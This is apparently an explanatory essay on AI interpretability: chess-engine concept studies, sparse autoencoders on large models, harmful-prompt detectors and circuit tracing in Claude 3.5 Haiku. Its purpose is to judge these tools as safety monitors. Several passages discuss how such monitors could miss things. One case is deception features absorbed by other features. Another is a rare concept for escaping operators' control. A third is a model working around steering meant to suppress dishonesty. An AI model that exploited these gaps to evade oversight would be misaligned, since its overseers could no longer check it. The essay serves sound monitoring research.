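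Their measure of success would be dangerous in that setting, too. They counted a grandmaster as having learned when he agreed with AlphaZero more often, which is reasonable because AlphaZero is the better player and only wants

 to win at chess. With a system whose aims might be harmful, people who came to agree with it more often might have learned something, or it might have misled them.

### Newer work on chess networks

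In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended this work to Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level even without search. They trained simpler replacements for its attention and feed-forward steps. Only a few features are active at a time in these replacements, and the researchers suppressed features one by one to see which affected a move.

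In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to features that overrated the defensive importance of a pawn on g2. This diagnosis is more specific than the move probabilities alone could provide, but it comes from a detailed study of one position, and they present it as a possible cause of such blind spots.

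Chess also let Lin and colleagues check their labels by computer. A feature labelled "opponent's knight" was active on exactly the squares that held one. A feature for threats of checkmate by the opposing queen matched its label less closely. The label was correct for 67% of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 10% of the squares where the label applied. They attribute such gaps to the network splitting one human idea among several narrower features.

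*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) explains engines' moves through familiar ideas, such as restricted pieces, and tests whether those ideas separate good continuations from bad ones in new positions. It does not test whether the engines use the same ideas internally. Such explanations could improve someone's chess, but they would be a poor basis for trusting an agent because they may not describe how it chooses its actions.

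Even a correct explanation may hold only in familiar conditions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays ordinary chess at elite grandmaster strength, with a rating of 2,750. Its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces move by the same rules but start in shuffled positions. The model might not use the concepts found in its ordinary games when it plays Chess960.

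### What an agent in the open world lacks

Several simplifying conditions made these results possible, and the small board may be the most important. Everything relevant to a Sokoban move fits on a 10-by-10 grid, and the network keeps its information about each square at a matching position in its activations. The agent that repaired the invoices worked with code, instructions and test results instead of a grid, and its model's activations aren't arranged by file or function.

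Larger networks also have many more activations to inspect. At ten minutes per channel, one person could inspect the Sokoban network's 96 channels in two working days. At the same rate, inspecting K3's 667,000 activations for a single token would take about 55 years of full-time work. This rough extrapolation underestimates the work, because single activations in transformers seldom have a clear meaning. The chess players who rated Leela's internal units for consistency gave ordinary neurons an average of 2.05 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for one type of extracted feature.

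Games also have known rules and a score, so a short program can list every legal chess move, check whether a label is correct and measure whether an edit made the agent play worse. A test suite does some of this checking for a coding agent. An AGI-scale agent that negotiated contracts or directed research would have no complete list of possible actions, and people might disagree for years about whether it had done well.

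Unlimited reruns are the one convenience of studying game-playing agents that would partly carry over to AGI-scale systems. Insiders can rerun the model on a recorded trajectory as often as they like, making a different edit each time. They can't rerun the customers, markets or power grids that the agent dealt with, so they would see what the agent would have done next but not how the world would have responded. A simulation could supply a response if it were realistic enough for the agent to behave as it would in the real world.

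## Finding features in a trillion-parameter model

The Sokoban network's channels were often easy to read, but any single number inside a language model may be high for unrelated texts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions across many numbers, usually with a sparse autoencoder. In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, described using one on Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Moonshot's trillion-parameter K2 that reasons in writing before it answers. Collecting the data took one night, but it is much harder to say how much of the model the result explains.

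### More concepts than numbers

The leading explanation for the mixed meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose a model has two numbers and needs to keep track of three concepts, "invoice", "French" and "bridge". It can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$w_{\text{invoice}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_{\text{French}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_{\text{bridge}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

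A text that contains the invoice concept with strength 2 produces the activations $(2, 0)$. To recover the concepts, the network takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths of the three concepts.

A French invoice, with strength 1 for both concepts, produces $(0.5, 0.87)$. The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects the right two concepts, but at half their strength. If all three concepts are present equally, they cancel out to $(0, 0)$, and the network can't distinguish this text from one that contains none of them.

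The arrangement works because most concepts are absent from most texts. If each of the three appeared independently in 1% of texts, all three would appear together in only one text in a million. A real model has thousands of numbers per layer, which leaves room for a vast number of directions that barely overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks arrange features in triangles, pentagons and similar shapes when they are trained to store more features than they have dimensions. It also warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Moreover, a number that reflects several concepts is not proof of superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network representing two concepts with two numbers could rotate both concepts' directions by 45 degrees. Each number would then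 depend on both concepts, even though the directions would still be perpendicular.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Someone studying a real model sees the activations but doesn't know the directions, or even how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that estimates the directions. The directions it finds make up a dictionary, and each entry is a candidate feature.

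Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a version with two steps. The encoder takes a list of activations $x$ and calculates how active each entry $i$ is:

$$f_i = \max(0,\ e_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the entries' directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts $e$, $b$, $d$ and $c$ to make the following loss as small as possible. With every $d_i$ scaled to length 1, it is

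$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the autoencoder for using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because many combinations of entries can rebuild the same activations. In the toy model, the entries for "invoice", "French" and "bridge" can rebuild $(2, 0)$ with strengths of 2, 0 and 0, or with 3, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both combinations have no error, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only the "invoice" entry.

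Strictly, the second term adds up the entries' strengths instead of counting how many are active. A sum is easier to train with, because training works by small adjustments and a count changes only in jumps. But it also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best value for "invoice" would be 1.95 instead of 2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the most active entries for each token.

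### From Claude 3 Sonnet to DeepSeek R1

In 2023, Anthropic tested the method on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A year later, Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token.

One entry responded to mistakes in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, in several programming languages, but not to misspellings in ordinary English. When the researchers turned it up, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they turned it down, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. A feature like this might have helped the invoice agent notice the faulty 1, but tracing the steps from there to the repair would require an attribution graph, a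 map of how features influence one another.

Soon afterwards, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. In 2025, Goodfire published two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes entries for behaviour such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another.

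Steering R1 was odd in two ways. First, changing an entry had no useful effect if Goodfire began at the first word of the model's reasoning. Goodfire had to wait until R1 had written a stock opening like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about", which the model seemed to treat as part of the prompt. Second, changing some entries too much made R1 return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. Goodfire suspects that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects itself, as reasoning models often do when an approach fails.

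If that is right, a capable agent might work around steering meant to suppress dishonesty. But the evidence is a handful of examples, and Goodfire had not studied the effect systematically.

### One night with Kimi K2 Thinking

An autoencoder for a model of this size needs activations from billions of tokens. At 100 tokens per second, collecting 3 billion would take about a year. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company collected that many in six hours.

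Goodfire started with SGLang, an open-source inference server, which is software that runs a model quickly for many users at once. To gain speed, the server joins unrelated texts into one long batch, cuts long texts into chunks, and splits the model across eight GPUs. These techniques also scramble the data. Goodfire modified the server to copy the activations after one layer, where the GPUs had already combined their results.

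The copy goes first to a reserved area of the chip's own memory, so the model can keep running without waiting. A second process moves it to the computer's main memory. A third process sorts the batch back into separate texts, labels each list of activations with the token it came from, and writes everything to disk.

Goodfire also saved time by having the model read existing text instead of writing new text, because a model can read many tokens at once. Each group of eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second, and ten groups ran together:

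$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}{10 \times 14{,}000} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds} \approx 6 \text{ hours}.$$

That is 480 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the collection would have cost about $1,400.

The amount of storage needed depends on the model's width. If K2 Thinking has the same width as the base version of K2, each token produces 7,168 numbers at the chosen layer, so 3 billion tokens produce about 21.5 trillion numbers, which take up 43 terabytes at two bytes each. Goodfire reports about 33 terabytes after compression, which is roughly 21 times the size of K3's weight file. Saving all 61 of K2's layers with the same compression would take about two petabytes.

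Goodfire then trained an autoencoder on this data and steered the model while it was reasoning by turning the autoencoder's entries up or down. The company considers this important because prompts generally affect a model's outputs but not the reasoning behind them.

The demonstration shows that the engineering works at a trillion parameters. It is weaker evidence that the method helps us understand the model, because Goodfire didn't report how many features it found, how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, or how often steering had the intended effect. Goodfire also didn't compare steering with a well-written prompt. Shi and colleagues review a comparison on two much smaller Gemma models, in which prompting scored higher than every steering method.

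Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. It had already offered customers the ability to steer a 70-billion-parameter model, as its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes, and Latent Space interviewed its staff in February 2026 about turning such research into a platform. This commercial interest is a reason to want quality scores before concluding that the features are good, but not a reason to doubt the speed or storage figures, which are consistent with each other.

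### Features that are still missing

More computing power has made dictionaries larger, but even the largest leave out many features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. About 65% of its 34 million entries were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Most dead entries were avoidable, since Gao and colleagues later cut the dead share to 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary.

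Rare concepts are harder to find. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with $N$ live entries has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in every $N$ tokens. Their dictionary, with 12 million live entries, would therefore tend to miss concepts that appear much less often than once in 12 million tokens. They thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude too short, and that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

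### Error that larger dictionaries don't remove

The Claude dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. To find out how much such errors matter, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from wiping out the layer entirely. Almost any reconstruction scores well on that measure because wiping out a layer is so destructive.

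Enlarging the dictionary helps less and less. Shi and colleagues cite a formula that other researchers fitted to autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. With $n$ entries, the unexplained share is about

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}.$$

For a million entries this gives 22.0%, and for 10 million, 20.2%. The formula suggests that no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested and isn't a proven limit. Some of the remainder may be structure the method isn't designed to capture, such as information that is active on nearly every token.

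The unexplained share is also a poor guide to what is missing. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 entries for the direction with the most variation, although that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. Conversely, a small unexplained share could contain something important.

### Entries that split or go silent

A larger dictionary can split a smaller one's entries as well as add new ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" entry in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The model might distinguish eleven aspects of San Francisco, but splitting can also happen when there is nothing to distinguish. One experiment that Shi and colleagues review used artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A dictionary with 1,000 random entries achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

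A model may represent some concepts with more than one direction. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside several models. An autoencoder tends to cover such a shape with many entries that each describe a small part of it.

The penalty on active entries causes another failure, called absorption. In a small Gemma model, one dictionary entry activated on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate entry for "short" also encoded the word's first letter, so activating that entry alone gave as good a reconstruction as activating both, with a smaller penalty.

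This is harmless in spelling, but it would be a serious problem for a safety monitor. An entry that seemed to detect deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception because a more specific entry had absorbed it, and the examples used to label the general entry would not reveal the gap.

### Checking that a label is right

Researchers usually name an entry after the texts that activate it most. Claude 3 Sonnet's best-known entry responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it strongly made the model describe itself as the bridge. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates this entry has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues argue that weak activations matter less, because the strongest ones have the most effect on behaviour. That argument reasonably supports the label for steering, but it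 is weaker for monitoring, where someone has to decide what a weak activation means.

People also see patterns too readily. Shi and colleagues recount an older experiment in which volunteers looked at the sentences that most activated a given direction in the language model BERT. They found a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates, 82% for randomly chosen directions, and only 14% for random groups of sentences.

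Automatic scores have a similar weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well a written description predicts an entry's activity, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data that the researchers created from known features, autoencoders explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features.

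Other tests are more encouraging. The recovery rate depended heavily on the type of autoencoder, and one type found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, though concepts in real text are not. Autoencoders trained on a chess-playing language model could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, against 0.01 for the same method on an untrained model, so sparse autoencoders do pick up something the model has learned. But ordinary probes scored 0.98 on the same boards, and ordinary text has no equivalent of the known board position to check features against.

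### Google DeepMind's disappointing results

Even when a model's true features are unknown, researchers can test whether the features they find are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to a model. They expected autoencoders to do especially well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

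The team trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used different datasets, different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

A linear probe trained directly on the activations was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. The best single autoencoder entry couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, although the team had predicted it would do better. Extra training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

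The autoencoder lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, the probe's score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The team couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single, simple feature for it. In either case, the autoencoder was the worse tool for detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind gave this line of research a lower priority.

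*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders outperformed simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement, even when examples were scarce or badly labelled. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers left open the possibility that a better kind of autoencoder would be useful.

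The best reply is that these tests favored the probes by naming the concept in advance. An autoencoder, like the search for new concepts in AlphaZero, produces candidates without anyone specifying what to look for. This helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. One of the entries that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably improved their linear probes too.

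*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists other successes, including removing a bias from a classifier and finding undesirable features in a model trained to judge answers. It also found that simpler methods could uncover the same kind of dataset problems. Sparse autoencoders therefore seem most useful for suggesting what to investigate, and a probe is usually better for detecting it afterwards. Such suggestions are valuable when a system's aims are unknown, but an incomplete dictionary can't show that a harmful aim is absent.

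### A model ten times larger

How would all this change for a model with 10 trillion parameters? A rough estimate needs four assumptions:

- The computing power needed to process one token grows tenfold. This is probably too high for models that use only some of their experts at a time.
- The dictionary also grows tenfold.
- The number of training tokens grows with the number of entries to the power 0.65, as Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4. Ten times the entries would then need about 4.5 times the tokens.
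- The model grows evenly in width and depth, so its width increases by the cube root of ten, or about 2.15 times.

| | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 billion | 13 billion |
| GPU-hours to collect activations | 480 | about 21,000 |
| Cost of collection at $3 per GPU-hour | $1,400 | about $64,000 |
| Storage for one layer | 33 terabytes | about 320 terabytes |
| Computing power to train the autoencoder | 1 (baseline) | about 96 |

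A large company could easily afford this for one layer, so size alone doesn't prevent collecting activations or training a dictionary. Coverage is the greater obstacle. By the Gemma formula, expanding a dictionary from one million to ten million entries would reduce the unexplained share by less than two percentage points, even if the model stayed the same size. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. A dictionary that grew along with the model might therefore explain no more of it than before, and perhaps less.

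Checking the labels in a dictionary ten times as large would also take ten times as long. At ten minutes per entry, one person would need about 1,000 years of full-time work to examine the 12 million live entries from Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 10,000 years for the larger dictionary. AI models can write and score labels much faster, but partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as trained ones on those scores.

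Rare concepts could be the most dangerous ones for a dictionary to miss. Suppose a model uses some concept only when its reasoning is about how to escape its operators' control, which happens once in a billion tokens. Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would contain about three examples, and the larger run about 13. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need around a billion live entries to have an even chance of including the concept.

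## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its answers

A dictionary of features lists concepts that a model may use, but it doesn't show how one concept leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which maps these connections for one prompt at a time. Anthropic's researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. They found that Haiku sometimes works out an intermediate fact before it answers, and sometimes picks a rhyming word before it writes the line. But the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

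### Building a more readable replacement

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) began by training a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's feed-forward steps. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations it reads, a transcoder uses its features to predict a step's output from its input, so it can replace that step.

"Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to its own layer's output and to the outputs of all later layers. If $a_k$ lists the strengths of the features in layer $k$, the transcoder's estimate of the feed-forward output in layer $\ell$ is

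$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, a_k,$$

where each $D_{k \to \ell}$ is a block of learned weights. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a concept that the model repeats in seven layers would need seven features, and the map would fill up with chains of near-duplicates.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active for each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so roughly a fifth of the variation in the feed-forward outputs was missing. Such errors build up from layer to layer. When the researchers ran a smaller, 18-layer model entirely on its replacement, it chose the same next token as the original in only half of a set of test cases. (They had left out the easiest tokens.)

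To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the replacement by running the original model on that prompt and adding the missing part of each output back in as an "error node". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

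### Drawing and testing the graph

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. An attribution graph is a map with features as its nodes and these contributions as its edges.

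Suppose a "say Austin" feature, which makes the model more likely to output that word, has three inputs. A "Texas" feature has strength 3 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" feature has strength 2 and weight 0.6, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total is

$$3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.6 + 0.3 = 3.0,$$

of which "Texas" supplies half. If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" through that path is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, or 40%.

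Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Software adds up each node's influence on the output over every path and removes the nodes and edges that matter least. This usually cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth, while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The result can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher labels the remaining features after reading texts that activate them, and groups similar features by hand.

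The graph describes only the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original. In the example, reversing "Texas" from 3 to −3 would lower the total to zero, so "say Austin" should switch off. The researchers make the same change inside Haiku and check whether it does.

To test the graphs more broadly, the researchers removed individual features and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But the predictions became much worse many layers after a change. The graphs seem fairly reliable for identifying which features affect which others, but less reliable for estimating the size of effects many layers later.

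### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first, and the output would be the same either way.

The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

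The researchers then suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

The best evidence came from swapping one state's features for another's. The researchers traced a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and found its "California" features. When they ran the Dallas prompt with the "Texas" features suppressed and the "California" features activated, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the model had only been repeating a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced California's capital.

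These tests confirm the outline of the circuit more than its details. The team usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. When they swapped in places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

### A rhyme chosen before its line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise until the last word, then pick one that rhymed and made sense.

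Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made Haiku write a line ending in "habit". Activating "green" made it write a sensible line ending in "green", even though that didn't rhyme. The same changes had no effect at any other token.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead.

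In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that Haiku can use such a plan. It is less clear how often Haiku makes one, because they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

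As in Sokoban, the researchers found a plan and changed it. But Haiku's plan covered one short line, while the Sokoban network could plan about 50 moves ahead. An agent's plan for a week of work might be spread over its notes, written reasoning and many separate runs of the model, so a graph of one token would show little of it.

### What the graphs leave out

The method takes attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction. The graph leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model located the earlier "Sally".

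Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that B was the option marked as correct, not how the model had recognised the right date. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

Error nodes can hide just as much. The researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitals and spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably did badly because its training data contained little text like this. Unusual inputs are also the ones where a safety investigator would most want to understand the model's behavior.

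Some computations depend on a feature staying off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress these defaults, so the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. If a name is familiar enough to activate the name features but the model has learned little about the person, it may make up an answer. A graph normally shows only active features, so it would omit the suppressed ones. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

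Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture in one to two hours. Testing that picture takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

### Checking the method on a known mechanism

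One way to test an explanation method is to use it on something people already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model, and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already shown in 2023 that certain neurons in this model suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

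Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and found several that promoted larger numbers, without having to specify what to look for or repeat the earlier study's laborious experiments. But the features did not together form the neat rule that Hanna and colleagues had described. For one of the likely answers, the most influential feature strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

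This result supports the claim that circuit tracing finds relevant parts of a computation, but it also shows that those parts can give a messier account than the one researchers already had. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and measured the effect of each one separately, so combining many prompts might give a cleaner account.

A more worrying possibility is that the replacement reaches the right answer through different steps than the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step connections that gave the same outputs. The penalty for using many features encouraged this. The study also found preliminary signs of similar discrepancies in real language models.

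For the Dallas prompt, such an error would remove the "Texas" step from the graph, leaving only a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". It therefore doesn't undermine the finding that Haiku uses "Texas", which the swap confirmed in the original model. But it could account for some of the apparent shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". If another graph showed only a shortcut, the model might still have done the intermediate reasoning.

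### Using the model's own neurons

Researchers may not need a replacement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside a feed-forward step, before the step's last block of weights mixes them. Earlier comparisons had often used the mixed outputs, which made neurons look much worse. Switching to the unmixed numbers made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

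The team tested this on grammar, such as whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb, $m$, and calculated the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the preference of the full model, $m(C)$ is the preference when every neuron outside the circuit is held at its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every neuron is held at its average. If the preference for "are" is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit alone, and 0 with every neuron at its average, the faithfulness is 0.95. With a better way of choosing neurons, about 200 were enough for near-perfect scores. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

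Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example. Software selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

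The researchers knew which groups to look for and chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, which could make the match look closer than it is. The changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence. Together with the Haiku experiments, they make it likely that different language models learn a similar two-step method for this kind of question.

Using the model's own neurons avoids the original method's reconstruction error and the need to train a transcoder with millions of features. This could matter for Kimi K3, because Arora and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models may have even sparser neuron circuits. But like the original method, theirs takes attention patterns as given, and they say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

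### Larger models and longer texts

Anthropic released tools for tracing open-weight models in May 2025, and researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. Researchers have since traced larger open models, but none nearly as large as the largest studied with dictionaries. *ADAG* (2026), by the same team as the neuron study, uses a language model to help describe the circuits. Its main experiments are on Llama 3.1 8B, and it repeats some of them on Qwen3 32B. K3 has about 88 times as many parameters as Qwen3 32B.

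Other researchers look for one circuit per task instead of one per prompt. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record activations on many prompts and use regression to predict later components from earlier ones. On 17 test tasks, their method made about as many errors as the most accurate existing method they tested, but took an average of 16 seconds instead of 49.

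They also used features from models of up to 9 billion parameters to remove a gender bias from a classifier, but traced a full circuit of features only in GPT-2 Small. That circuit linked hunger and thirst to words such as "himself", apparently because the training sentences often contained both. Regression can turn a coincidence like this into a link that isn't a step in the computation, so its circuits need the same testing as any others.

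For long texts, the number of tokens is a bigger problem than the number of parameters. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages over each turn of a conversation, so the graph has one set of features per turn instead of one per token. It traces a 14-turn conversation in which a model goes from refusing a user's requests to producing repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. A path traced by hand leads from the nonsense back through a feature for adversarial prompts to earlier features for nuclear weapons and domination.

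Anthropic asks readers of its *Circuits Updates* (2026), which also presents this approach, to treat the posts like early experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) saves work in another way, by tracing only selected parts of a model's reasoning, and combines the results into graphs of whole sentences.

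### The hours needed for an agent's run

How long would it take to trace a whole agent run of 100,000 tokens? That is not an unusually long run, since the steered Qwen model in REVEAL read about 144,000 tokens per task. The estimate below uses two hours per graph, the upper end of Lindsey and colleagues' range, and 2,000 working hours in a year. If someone drew a graph for every token, the work would take

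$$100{,}000 \times 2 = 200{,}000 \text{ hours, or about 100 years.}$$

Much of a run is instructions and tool results that the agent only reads, so the table also includes a case where the agent wrote a fifth of the tokens and a case where the investigator traces only one token in every hundred. The last column applies the success rate of about a quarter.

| Tokens traced | Graphs | Hours | Years for one person | Graphs giving satisfying insight |
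|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Only those the agent wrote | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20 | 5,000 |
| One in every hundred | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 250 |

These figures are extrapolations from short prompts and are probably too optimistic. At 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features before pruning, and a 100,000-token run has 23.5 million. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, so the longer run would have about 100 million times as many.

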